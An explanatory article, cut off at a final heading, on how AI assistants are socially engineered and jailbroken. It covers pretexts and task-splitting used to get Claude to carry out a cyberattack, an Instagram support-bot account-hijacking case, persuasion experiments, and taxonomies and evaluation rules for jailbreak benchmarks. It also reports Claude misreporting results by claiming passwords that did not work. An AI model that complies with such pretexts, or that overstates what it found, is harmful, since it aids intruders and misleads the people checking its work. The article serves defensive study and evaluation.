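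Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators had to get past its refusals. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was taking part in defensive testing. If that had been true, much of the work would have been legitimate penetration testing. Anthropic puts "social engineering" in quotation marks when it uses the term for this false story.

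The operators also divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, which their own software handed to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The false story made the work appear authorised, and the division hid the overall attack from each instance. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key", but an outsider can't tell how much the group could have done with the story alone.

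Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scanning to intrusion, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack, rather than the pretext, triggered detection, and by then the group had already launched its campaign. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified victims and authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier. This is the company's account of its own product, and the case is public because the group was active enough to be noticed. A group using the same pretext for a smaller operation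 might have left no unusual activity to detect.

### Why refusal training can't settle who is telling the truth

An honest tester and a spy can send the same text, and refusal training cannot make the model help one and refuse the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the difficulty exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{liar} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{liar})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{liar})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

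The left side is the odds that the sender is lying, given the message. If liars and honest people are equally likely to write that message, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the message provides no evidence about whether the sender is lying.

Suppose 1,000 people tell an assistant that they have permission to test a client's system, and ten of them are lying. A model that always accepts the claim helps ten intruders, and one that always rejects it turns away 990 professionals. Complying at random half the time is arguably worse than either policy, because it turns away about 495 professionals on their first attempt and still gives an intruder who tries five times a 97% chance of getting help.

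In practice the text usually contains some evidence. A clumsy liar gets the jargon wrong, or claims a client's permission and then asks how to hide from that client. Training can teach a model to respond to such signs. But an attacker can copy the messages of honest professionals and learn from each refusal which details to change, and the fraction gets closer to 1 as the imitation improves.

Training can also take the stakes into account. If one in 1,000 people asking is lying and could use the answer to cause mass casualties, the model should refuse all 1,000, and no pretext will work. If the worst outcome is mild, the model can believe everyone. The decision is hardest between these extremes, where the answer could do serious harm but many people have a good reason to want it. Many requests in cybersecurity and customer service are like this. In customer service, for example, the person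 asking about an account is usually its owner.

### The Instagram support assistant

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to email addresses the attackers controlled. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) puts the number at 20,225. Videos on Telegram show attackers first using a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to appear to be in the same region as the account's owner. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that the assistant sent a confirmation code to the new address and then a link for resetting the password. The hijacked accounts included the Obama White House account.

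Meta said the tool itself "functioned as intended", but a bug had kept a separate piece of code from comparing the new address with the one on file. On this account, the attackers used a pretext by posing as the owners, but they did not talk the assistant into breaking a rule. The software that should have rejected their claim let it through. A more suspicious assistant might have stopped some of them, but a working check would have stopped them however the assistant responded.

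The attackers lied to the assistant about whose password they were asking it to reset. Resetting passwords was its job, so they overrode nobody's instructions, and The Decoder's label for the attack, "prompt injection", fits poorly. The article also uses the term "confused deputy", taken from the website The CyberSec Guru, which means a program that has more privileges than the person asking and uses them on that person's behalf. This term is more helpful because it draws attention to what the program may do and for whom.

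The published accounts conflict on some details. The Decoder says the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, while Meta says they could enter only accounts whose owners had not switched it on. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, dates the discovery to 31 May, but The Decoder reports an emergency fix on the evening of 29 May. Meta has the records, but it also has an interest in how the incident looks. These conflicts would not change the verdict under the shop's threat model, because someone who could only type in the chat window changed another customer's account. That is a breach whether the fault was in the model or in the code behind it.

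### What verification and monitoring cost

If the conversation can't show who is asking, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. For account recovery, the simplest source is ordinary software that the assistant cannot overrule. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the original email address or to a device the owner has already verified. This would stop most strangers, but it would also stop owners who have lost both the device and the address, who are among those who most need account recovery.

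Verified access, such as OpenAI's vetted accounts for security professionals, lets the assistant rely on an account's status instead of a claim in the chat. Applicants must provide personal information, and a student or freelancer without the right credentials may have to wait or go without access. Verifying someone's identity also doesn't establish what they are doing, because a vetted tester can still attack a system that no client has asked her to test.

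Attackers can also deceive the verifier. The Decoder relays a claim that when Meta's automated identity check was triggered, the attackers passed it with selfie videos generated from the victims' public photos. If employees do the verifying instead, attackers have a reason to deceive them. A developer that relies on verified access therefore has to include attacks on the staff who grant it in its threat model.

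Monitoring across sessions is the remedy that worked against GTG‑1002. It generally works only after some of the damage is done, and it requires the developer to keep records of everyone's conversations. An attacker can respond by spreading the work over several accounts or several companies' models. Monitoring also leaves the problem of identity, because a real penetration test involves days of scanning and password testing too, and an honest firm and a spy may produce the same pattern. The developer can use monitoring to decide which accounts to investigate, but someone may still have to phone the client to check that it hired the firm.

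### Is "social engineering" more than an analogy?

A pretext works on a chat assistant when the assistant acts on a claim it hasn't checked, much as a web form can accept a false date of birth. Comparing the assistant to a gullible person therefore explains little about why pretexts work. The comparison is still useful to designers, because banks and help desks have long experience with callers who lie about who they are, and a business can borrow their procedures for its assistant.

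If the analogy holds for persuasion, techniques from social psychology should work on models, and experiments can test this. Meincke and colleagues think models do respond to influence as people do, and call this behaviour "parahuman". They attribute it to training on vast amounts of human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favours and stick to their commitments, and to further training that rewards answers human raters find polite and cooperative. All seven principles of persuasion they tested raised compliance on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. These increases would be unexpected if the wording of a request had only random effects.

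Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gives reasons for doubt. In the door-in-the-face technique, a person makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 experiment, half of the people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. Jordan tested the technique on nine models in August 2026. The small request was for an opinion about which institution of a given kind deserved a particular criticism. The large request was for a ranking of all such institutions, a declaration that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult for anyone who disagreed.

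| Model | Complied when asked directly | Complied after refusing the larger request | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT‑5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 (not significant) |
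| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The technique worked on four Claude models but backfired on a fifth and on the largest OpenAI and Google models tested. Haiku 4.5 is particularly hard to reconcile with the analogy, because all seven of Cialdini's principles raised its compliance in the study by Meincke and colleagues. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam also found that models differed, with authority being the most effective principle on Phi‑4 and the least effective on Llama 3.

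People also vary in how they respond to door-in-the-face. Its average effect on them is small, and it reverses when the opening request seems excessive or illegitimate. Perhaps GPT‑5.6 Sol responded to Jordan's opening demand in that way. A defender of the analogy could point to this variation, but the analogy can't predict whether compliance will rise or fall unless somebody can say in advance which models will find which requests illegitimate.

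Jordan also found that the content of a request could matter more than the tactic. When he tried the technique on refused requests from public test sets, no model became significantly more compliant. Most of those requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. He then rewrote 265 refused requests of this kind to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models stopped refusing in 263 cases. An attacker who wants instructions gains little from an explanation, which is different and usually less dangerous.

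The analogy therefore seems useful for finding attacks to test, but unreliable for predicting which of them will work on a given model. To learn whether its assistant gives in to flattery, or to a smaller request made after a larger one is refused, a developer has to test both on that assistant and test them again when the model changes.

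## How do published taxonomies sort the attacks?

Developers can't test an assistant against every possible wording, so they need to sort attacks into kinds and try some of each. Research groups have published several taxonomies for this purpose, which sort attacks by how the prompt works, how the attacker reaches the model, what harm the attacker wants, or what the attacker knows and can do. The choice of taxonomy affects the results because developers usually don't test attacks that fall outside its categories.

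Suppose a user falsely tells an assistant that she is a hospital toxicologist and asks for help with a crime novel. Over six messages she moves from the plot to the poison, and in the last one she asks for details that the assistant's policy forbids. A taxonomy could classify this conversation by the false claim about her profession, by the fictional frame, or by the gradual move toward the forbidden request.

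### Sorting by how the prompt works

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes shared tests of AI systems, grouped the prompts in an early version of its jailbreak benchmark under informal labels. Users then found it hard to tell which kinds of attack a model resisted. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy to replace those labels. The draft, version 0.7, doesn't rank any models, because the team had not yet measured how reliable its automated judges were on each kind of attack.

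The taxonomy has to meet six requirements. It covers only attacks that manipulate a single prompt. Its top level sorts prompts by how they get past the safeguards, not by the harm that results. Each prompt belongs to exactly one of the lowest-level categories, or "leaves". Each branching point divides prompts by a single criterion. Every category contains prompts that a tester can run, and the categories together cover the major families of attack.

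The team sorted the attacks into four families. Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning. Encoding abuse hides the request in another representation, such as a computer code or a rigid data format. Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or to play a character who has none. Composition and ordering relies on how the attacker arranges harmless and harmful parts within one message.

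Maple and colleagues fix the boundaries by writing an "axis sentence" for each branching point, which states the criterion for choosing between the branches. Each leaf has a definition, an example, and cues for what to include and exclude. They drafted the tree, tried to place published attacks on it, and revised it wherever an attack fitted two leaves or none. They repeated this until the tree stopped changing.

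The taxonomy is meant to categorise prompts only by what a labeller can observe in them, but one boundary in the perturbation family seems to break this rule. "Plain" perturbations are manual edits for one prompt. "Transfer" perturbations are meant for reuse and usually come from automated rewriting or a long search. Both groups include paraphrases, and a labeller who sees only a paraphrased request can't tell how the attacker produced it or whether they planned to reuse it.

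Maple and colleagues also score eight earlier taxonomies against their six requirements. None meets more than three, while their own meets all six. These scores are limited evidence of overall quality, because the requirements describe what this benchmark needs, and people building a taxonomy for another purpose may have good reasons to ignore some of them.

### Seven families with overlapping labels

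*Guarding the Guardrails* also sorts by mechanism, but one conversation can have several labels. Its seven families come from earlier literature, and the team refined them with an experiment. Forty-eight master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva‑7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three attacking messages each, and 185 of the conversations succeeded.

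| Family | How the attack is meant to work | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role, or sets the request in a story, game or research project, so that it seems less serious | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Gives the model a second aim that competes with its safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Breaks up the request or buries it in a long or complicated task | 289 | 13.1% |
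| Persuasion | Puts social pressure on the model | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Fills the conversation with false premises, bad examples or gradually worsening requests | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text with odd spellings, codes or less common languages | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the user or the model has special permissions | 100 | 11.0% |

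The success rates are a poor guide to which family is most dangerous. Most conversations had several labels, and a success counts towards every labelled family, including any that contributed nothing. The differences between families are also fairly small and come from one small model. In another 110 conversations the students used no technique, and 6.4% of those also succeeded.

Taxonomies use "data poisoning" to mean different things. It usually means corrupting the data that a developer trains a model on, and Maple and colleagues use it that way when they rule it out of scope. *Guarding the Guardrails* uses it to mean corrupting the conversation, which any user can do by typing.

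The seven families are less strictly separated than the MLCommons leaves. The team briefly defines each technique, cross-references the names other researchers use, and accepts that some techniques belong to two families. For example, hiding harmful content in a request to summarise or complete a text counts as goal conflict but overlaps with cognitive overload, so an annotator can apply both labels.

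### Sorting by access and interaction

*From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, by Zhou, Sun and Meng, surveys 43 attack methods from 36 papers and classifies each one twice. The technical taxonomy sorts each method by the weakness it exploits. The model may have seen too little of some language or format in training, or it may have learned human habits that an attacker can exploit. Its attention may be spread too thinly over a long prompt, or the model may tend to continue from whatever words an answer starts with.

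Their operational taxonomy sorts methods by how an attacker carries them out, along four dimensions. The interaction method is one-shot if the attacker queries the target once, iterative if the queries come in sequence, and parallel if the attacker sends several at once. The semantic dimension separates prompts in natural language from distorted ones, and 35 of the 43 methods use natural language. Model accessibility is whether the target, and any model that helps the attacker, is open or closed. The last dimension is the role of language models in the attack. They may write the prompts, evaluate the answers, or both.

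An attack can be iterative without being multi-turn. An attacker can try a hundred versions of a prompt, each in a new conversation, until one works, and the resulting jailbreak has only one turn. The MLCommons taxonomy can accommodate such a jailbreak, and Maple and colleagues explicitly include prompts found by automated search. A benchmark limited to single-turn attacks can therefore represent a persistent attacker, though not one who builds up a conversation.

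The survey also looks for links between the two taxonomies. Methods that search for a human habit to exploit tend to be iterative, with a correlation of 0.57 (1 is a perfect match). That is not very surprising, since a search usually takes repeated queries.

The operational dimensions are closer to a threat model than the mechanism families are, because they describe some of what an attacker must be able to do. But they describe methods from research papers rather than the people who attack deployed assistants. Zhou and colleagues included only methods with a clear procedure and quantitative experiments, which excludes attacks that a fraudster improvises. They also treat reliance on open models as an advantage because it makes an attack easier to reproduce, which matters more to a researcher than to a criminal, who only needs the attack to work.

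### Sorting by the harm sought

Many risk management frameworks sort attacks by the harm they could cause. Maple and colleagues put OWASP's list in this group, along with one from the US standards institute NIST. AILuminate, MLCommons' benchmark for ordinary safety testing, has its own harm taxonomy. Its broad groups cover physical hazards, non-physical hazards such as harassment and privacy violations, and advice that depends on context, such as medical or legal guidance without proper safeguards. Scoring uses narrower categories, such as violent crimes or suicide and self-harm.

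A request belongs to the same harm category however the attacker disguises it, so a question about poisoning someone gets the same label in plain words, in code or in a novel. Maple and colleagues therefore treat hazards and attacks as independent dimensions, which lets a tester combine any hazard with any attack. Ten hazard categories and the four MLCommons attack families, for instance, would give 40 combinations. The tester could check whether a disguise that works for one harm also works for the others.

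Harm labels alone are little help in fixing a failure. One user may have got details about a poison by using an odd encoding and another by using a fictional frame, and these failures probably need different fixes. But an operator deciding which failures matter has to start from the harm. The owner of an online shop, for example, cares whether a stranger can get a customer's address, and the method matters little to her.

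### Describing the attacker

Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models*, first sort attacks by the attacker's access. They call an attacker who can only send queries "black-box" and one who has the model's weights "white-box". They then sort by technique and let one attack have several tags. The black-box category is an awkward fit for attacks that change the settings controlling how a model chooses each word. The team puts them there, but notes that a hosted model's programming interface usually doesn't offer those settings.

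The team also describes the attacker along six dimensions, which cover much of what a threat model needs. The table gives an invented entry for each dimension, using the false toxicologist as the example.

| Dimension | Entry for the false toxicologist |
|---|---|
| Goal | To get details that the assistant's policy forbids |
| Knowledge | Black-box: she sees only the answers |
| Capability | At most 40 messages, with no other language model to help her |
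| Stealth | Her messages must get past an automated filter |
| Interaction pattern | Multi-turn |
| Resource budget | One evening, one account and no money |

Separate dimensions describe the defender's goal, where the defence acts, which attacks the defender knows about, whether the defence adapts, and how much time, extra computation or human work it may use.

Hong and colleagues want researchers to state such assumptions as "machine-readable profiles" so that software can hold them constant when comparing attacks. Their test platform does part of this in five steps.

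1. The researcher writes a configuration file that names a model *M*, an attack *A*, a defence *D*, a sample of harmful requests *S* and a judge *J*.
2. The software checks that the parts fit together. It treats models that other companies host as black boxes, so it won't run an attack that needs the weights against one of them. It also enforces limits on queries.
3. The attack produces a prompt, and the software counts every call to a model along the way. If an attacker calls a helper model 90 times and the target ten times, the cost is 100 queries.
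4. The judge marks each answer as harmful or safe, and the software calculates the attack success rate for that combination of the five parts.
5. The software saves the versions, settings and random seeds, together with a fingerprint of the data, so that someone else can repeat the run.

Counting the helper's calls makes comparisons fairer, because an attack that seems to need few calls may have relied on many calls to the helper. Software can easily check access and query limits. The attacker's goal and need for stealth are harder to check because they depend on what the judge counts as harmful and which defences the researcher has switched on.

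A more basic difficulty is that the configuration names an attack, not an attacker, and the false toxicologist could try another method if the first failed. One remedy is to fix her limits first, collect the set 𝒜 of all the implemented attacks that she could carry out within them, and report the highest success rate:

$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \text{ASR}(M, A, D, S, J)$$

This still underestimates an attacker who changes method from one request to the next.

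Hong and colleagues' data also falls short of their plan. They complain that public collections rarely record what an attacker needed to know or how much an attack cost, but their own collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts doesn't record the attacker's knowledge, abilities or budget. Its five columns hold the system prompt, the user's prompt, the source, whether the prompt is a jailbreak, and whether it uses a tactic. A researcher can't use these columns to pick out the prompts that a particular attacker could have written.

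### The same conversation in each taxonomy

The false toxicologist's conversation gets very different treatment from each taxonomy. These placements follow the published definitions, but some of them are judgement calls.

| Taxonomy | Where the conversation goes | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | Out of scope, because it has several turns | Nowhere |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Impersonation and fiction, for the novel; data poisoning, for the gradual approach; perhaps persuasion, for the claimed expertise | Two or three families |
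| Zhou and colleagues, operational | Iterative; natural language; closed target; no helper model | Once on each dimension |
| AILuminate's hazards | Probably violent crimes | Once |
| Hong and colleagues, techniques | Intent concealment, for the cover story; gradual escalation, for the approach | At least twice |
| Hong and colleagues, attacker | The six entries in the earlier table | Once |

A taxonomy can give an attack a single entry and still describe it poorly. The operational dimensions don't record the lie or the novel, so they would be the same for someone who asked repeatedly and honestly for the same details. AILuminate would give the conversation the same label as a blunt question about poison. *Guarding the Guardrails* describes the method in much more detail, but it doesn't cover what the user knew or how long she was willing to keep trying.

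Suppose she puts everything into one message, with the false profession first, then the plot, then the forbidden question. The MLCommons taxonomy now covers the attack but could place it in either of two categories. Overt carriers include role-play and, apparently, some forms of deception about context. The composition and ordering category includes harmless framing followed by a harmful request, and scenarios that support such a request. A labeller has to decide which mechanism dominates. If none clearly does, Maple and colleagues leave the prompt out and reserve such cases for a future version.

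### Should each prompt have only one category?

The main benefit of the one-category rule is that it allows a balanced sample. Suppose a model gives in to 50% of encoding attacks and 10% of attacks from each of the other three MLCommons families. With equal numbers from each family, the overall success rate is 20%. If overt carriers make up 70% of the prompts and the other families 10% each, the rate is

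$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.14$$

or 14%, although the model hasn't changed. Maple and colleagues worry about this kind of distortion because well-known role-play prompts tend to dominate informal collections. If a prompt could count in two categories, the sizes of the categories would also add up to more than the number of prompts, and the benchmark would seem to cover more than it does.

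The rule should also make labels easier to reproduce, because two organisations that follow the same criteria ought to put a prompt under the same leaf. A later version of the taxonomy can add a leaf without moving old prompts. Comparisons over time depend on this stability, since a change in success rates might otherwise come from relabelling.

However, the rule hides combinations, which were common among the students who attacked Minerva. *Guarding the Guardrails* reports 2,296 labels across seven families for 1,364 conversations, so keeping one family per conversation would discard at least 932 labels, or about 41%. Combinations may also be more effective than their parts. In one of the most successful pairs, students gave the model a harmful aim alongside a legitimate one and supplied text for it to treat as its own earlier words or opening phrase. This pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations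 (30%), compared with about 14% of all conversations, but a sample of 20 is weak evidence.

Treating each combination as its own category would keep the information, but the number of categories grows quickly. Seven families have 127 possible combinations, including each family alone. At 100 prompts each, a benchmark would need 12,700 prompts instead of 700. A compromise that needs fewer prompts would be to give each prompt one main category for sampling and let labellers record any other techniques separately. The benchmark could then stay balanced, and a researcher could still look up how the combined attacks did.

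The strict rule also makes the attacks look tidier than they are. Maple and colleagues kept revising the taxonomy until every attack they had collected fitted exactly one leaf. But they had already excluded sources that gave too little detail to place an attack clearly, and they leave out attacks that mix mechanisms with no dominant one.

### How consistently do people apply the labels?

Two people can label the same attack differently even when the definitions are clear. Zhou and colleagues had all three authors classify each attack independently, settle their disagreements by discussion, and return to borderline cases once they had labelled everything. This is a sensible way to produce one agreed table, but labellers elsewhere can't join the discussion, so agreement after it is weaker evidence than agreement before it that they would choose the same labels.

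*Guarding the Guardrails* compares its human labels with GPT‑5's on 91 successful attacks. GPT‑5 found 22% of the families that the human annotators had marked, and 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. On the narrower categories one level down, its score rose from 14% to 20%.

These figures are low, but they don't measure how often two people would agree. GPT‑5's task was also slightly different, because it had to name the techniques likely to make the assistant comply in its next answer, while the annotators labelled the techniques in the whole conversation. GPT‑5 could have left out a failed technique for good reason and still received a lower score.

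The taxonomy helped more with the simpler task of detecting an attack. GPT‑5 recognised 60 of the 91 conversations as jailbreak attempts without the taxonomy and 71 with it. All 91 were attacks, so a detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether the taxonomy also made GPT‑5 more likely to flag honest users' conversations.

Results may not carry over from one taxonomy to another, even when each uses its labels consistently. The persuasion attack by Zeng and colleagues, which rewrites a harmful request using techniques from social psychology, would belong to the persuasion family in *Guarding the Guardrails*. Hong and colleagues give it three tags, for concealing intent, using a language model to write the prompts, and exploiting weaknesses in the target's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues list it twice because the original experiments included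 both a broad scan and an iterative version. A developer who reads in one report that an assistant resists "persuasion" can't look up the same category in the other two.

### Attacks that a taxonomy excludes in advance

A taxonomy's scope excludes some attacks before anyone runs a test. Maple and colleagues leave out multi-turn conversations, attacks on training, faults in the surrounding software, and instructions planted in documents or tool outputs. They also exclude cross-language attacks, although they mention translation among the families a good taxonomy should cover. *Guarding the Guardrails* gives requests in less common languages their own subcategory.

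They also exclude attacks that depend mainly on social engineering, but their examples are phishing and persuasion campaigns, which target people. A lie told to the assistant in a single message therefore seems to remain in scope, though a reader who takes "social engineering" to mean deceiving the assistant could easily conclude the opposite.

There are good reasons for a narrow scope. In a multi-turn attack, each message may depend on the model's last answer, so two models rarely face exactly the same test. A fixed set of single prompts is easier to label and repeat. Maple and colleagues also list their exclusions so that readers know what a result measures.

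The taxonomies by Hong and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues cover only text, so a harmful instruction in a picture falls outside both. *Guarding the Guardrails* concentrates on prompts that people write by hand. Its students could use trigger phrases that earlier researchers had found by automated search, but the team counted conversations that relied mainly on these phrases separately from its seven families. Of those 51 conversations, 12 succeeded (23.5%), a higher rate than for any of the seven families.

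The MLCommons exclusions would remove some of the most likely attacks on the online shop. They cover instructions in outside content, such as a planted review, and multi-turn strategies, such as a fraudster winning the assistant's trust over several messages. They also cover faults in the code behind the assistant, such as the one that let the Instagram attackers succeed. A shop's assistant could therefore resist every prompt in such a benchmark and still be vulnerable to all three kinds of attack.

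## How do an evaluation's rules change its result?

Evaluators decide which attacks to include, how long attackers may keep trying, and which answers count as successes. Each decision can change the success rate even if the assistant stays the same. Researchers argued about such rules long before today's chat assistants, mostly in work on image classifiers.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) criticised a large body of work on defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool a neural network. In a typical paper, the attacker received a randomly chosen image and could alter it only slightly, often too little for a person to notice. Well over fifty papers used rules like these, and many cited security as their motivation. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to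 make their changes undetectable, and couldn't find a convincing one.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" uses the stop sign as an example. Several papers imagined an attacker who subtly alters a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. But that attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A defence against subtle alterations would therefore do little to protect the car, though it may still be good science. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, defended some of this work as basic research.

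### What may the attacker do?

Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, permitted actions and order of play. A targeted attacker needs one particular error, while an untargeted attacker accepts any error. Chat assistants face both, such as a fraudster who needs a particular customer's address and a prankster who wants any embarrassing reply. An attacker's knowledge ranges from full access to the model and its training data down to a limited number of queries, and this range applies to chat assistants with little change.

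The permitted actions need more translation. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the online shop's assistant.

| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Closest case for the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A given input, changed so little that nobody could notice | None that they found convincing | Probably none |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed but still watchable | A tester who must disguise a fixed forbidden request without changing what it asks for |
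| Anything that looks innocent to a person | A television advert with a hidden command for a voice assistant | A planted review that the shop's staff must not notice |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam that still delivers its advertisement | A request for weapons help, in any wording that gets the technical answer |
| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it | A curious user who wants any silly reply |

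Most research on adversarial images limited attackers to changes that people would not notice. That restriction matters least for chat assistants, because a user in a private chat has nobody to hide the message from except the developer's filters and monitoring.

An evaluation's result depends on whether the attackers or the defender must commit first. If the attackers commit to their method first, the defender can collect examples and train on them. If the defender commits first, the defence has to withstand attacks designed afterwards. With chat assistants, the two sides take turns, as developers release a model, users find jailbreaks, and the developers patch it. Testing against a fixed list of old jailbreaks makes the attackers commit first, which probably makes the defence look stronger than it is.

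Gilmer and colleagues show how much an attacker's permitted actions can matter by testing a well-known defence for a program that reads handwritten digits. The defence was claimed to withstand only small changes to an image, and at the time nobody had broken it within that limit, despite many attempts. When the attacker could change the background freely, as long as the digit stayed legible, the defence failed completely. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, typically caused an error within about six queries. Both attacks fall outside the original claim, but a website that wants to block prohibited pictures would get little use from the defence, because uploaders can change the background freely.

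The least skilled attacker of an image-recognition program submits unaltered images until it gets one wrong. Some defences made this easier by raising the error rate on such images. The equivalent attack on a chat assistant is to ask for forbidden help in plain words. An evaluator who tries only elaborate jailbreaks could miss that a model answers blunt requests, as Grok 4.5 sometimes did in FAR.AI's tests.

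*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences by Carlini, Athalye and other researchers, argues that no experiment can properly test a claim of robustness without a stated threat model. If the claim sets no limits on the attacker, it is usually trivial to refute. If the defender can add limits after each successful attack, nobody can ever refute it. The claim "our assistant is safe" is as hard to test as a claim about an image classifier that doesn't specify the attacker.

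### Changing the goal or the access

For a particular assistant, the attack success rate depends on the attacker's goal, access and budget, and on the judge:

$$\text{ASR} = f(\text{goal}, \text{access}, \text{budget}, \text{judge})$$

An evaluator can see the effect of each of the four rules by changing it while holding the other three fixed. Comparing two assistants' rates is fair only if all four rules match.

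FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 show how the choice of goal can change the result. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks, with the same access and judge, in five domains of harm. They found universal jailbreaks (here, combinations that succeed on at least 75% of a domain's requests) for chemical, explosive, cyber, and radiological and nuclear threats, but none for biology, where the earlier Grok 4.3 had ten. An evaluator who tested only biology would have concluded that Grok 4.5 was safer, although it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four domains.

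Access is easy to overlook because different ways of reaching the same model can look alike. FAR.AI used the developers' programming interfaces, which let some of its techniques set up a persona in the system prompt and others invent earlier turns in which the model has already complied. A customer typing in the shop's chat window can't do either, so the shop's assistant may resist some attacks that work on the underlying model. But the assistant also has access to order records that attackers could try to steal, and the underlying model doesn't.

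More access should never make an attacker less successful, because the attacker can always ignore the extra access. Gilmer and colleagues call the opposite result "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. Suppose attackers in a test succeed 12% of the time with queries alone and 5% of the time when they also have the model's weights. The testers probably used a poor method for exploiting the weights.

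### How many tries does the attacker get?

If each try has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If an attack has a 0.5% chance of working on each try, the chance of at least one success is about 39% in 100 tries and about 99% in 1,000. One evaluator could therefore correctly report that the attack almost never works for a casual user who tries it once, while another correctly reports that it almost always works for someone who can automate 1,000 attempts.

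The calculation goes wrong if some requests are much harder than others. Suppose a model never answers 90 out of 100 forbidden requests, and answers each of the other ten with a 5% chance per try. The average success rate for a single try is still 0.5%. After 100 tries at each request, the attacker will have answers to nearly all of the ten but none of the other 90, so the success rate levels off at 10% instead of approaching 100%. An evaluator who tries each request only once can't distinguish this model from one with a 0.5% chance of answering every request, and so should report how the success rate grows with the number of tries.

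A success rate for prompt injection should be reported with the number of attacks allowed, because allowing more attacks can raise it. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the AI safety company Gray Swan measured how often attackers compromised models within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. If the attacks were independent and equally likely to work, these figures would imply a success rate per attack of about 0.16% on Argon and 17% on Nemotron. Under the same assumptions, Argon's 2.3% would rise to about 21% with 150 attacks.

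The defender can also limit the number of attempts. Gilmer and colleagues note that a website might ban a user the first time they upload a prohibited picture, so an evaluator could reasonably assume only a few queries. If a developer closes an account after 20 flagged attempts, an attacker with a 0.5% chance per try has less than a 10% chance of succeeding with each account, and needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who only counts harmful answers doesn't measure the effect of closing accounts.

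### An attacker who learns from failure

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, but an adaptive attacker uses each refusal to improve the next attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of a set of published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They broke most of the defences, including many that had reported attack success rates near zero.

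FAR.AI's leaderboard leaves out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, because they would cost too much to run on every combination of attack and request. Timm and colleagues do allow follow-up messages, but they write these in advance and send them regardless of what the model answers. They also acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Leaving out adaptive attacks therefore probably matters most for the two models that did best.

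A model can pass a benchmark when experienced testers still expect to break it, perhaps because the benchmark runs through a fixed list of attacks, while testers keep changing their approach until something works. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker says his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. He also attributes improved defences to developers' effort and investment rather than to models becoming smarter.

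### What counts as a successful answer?

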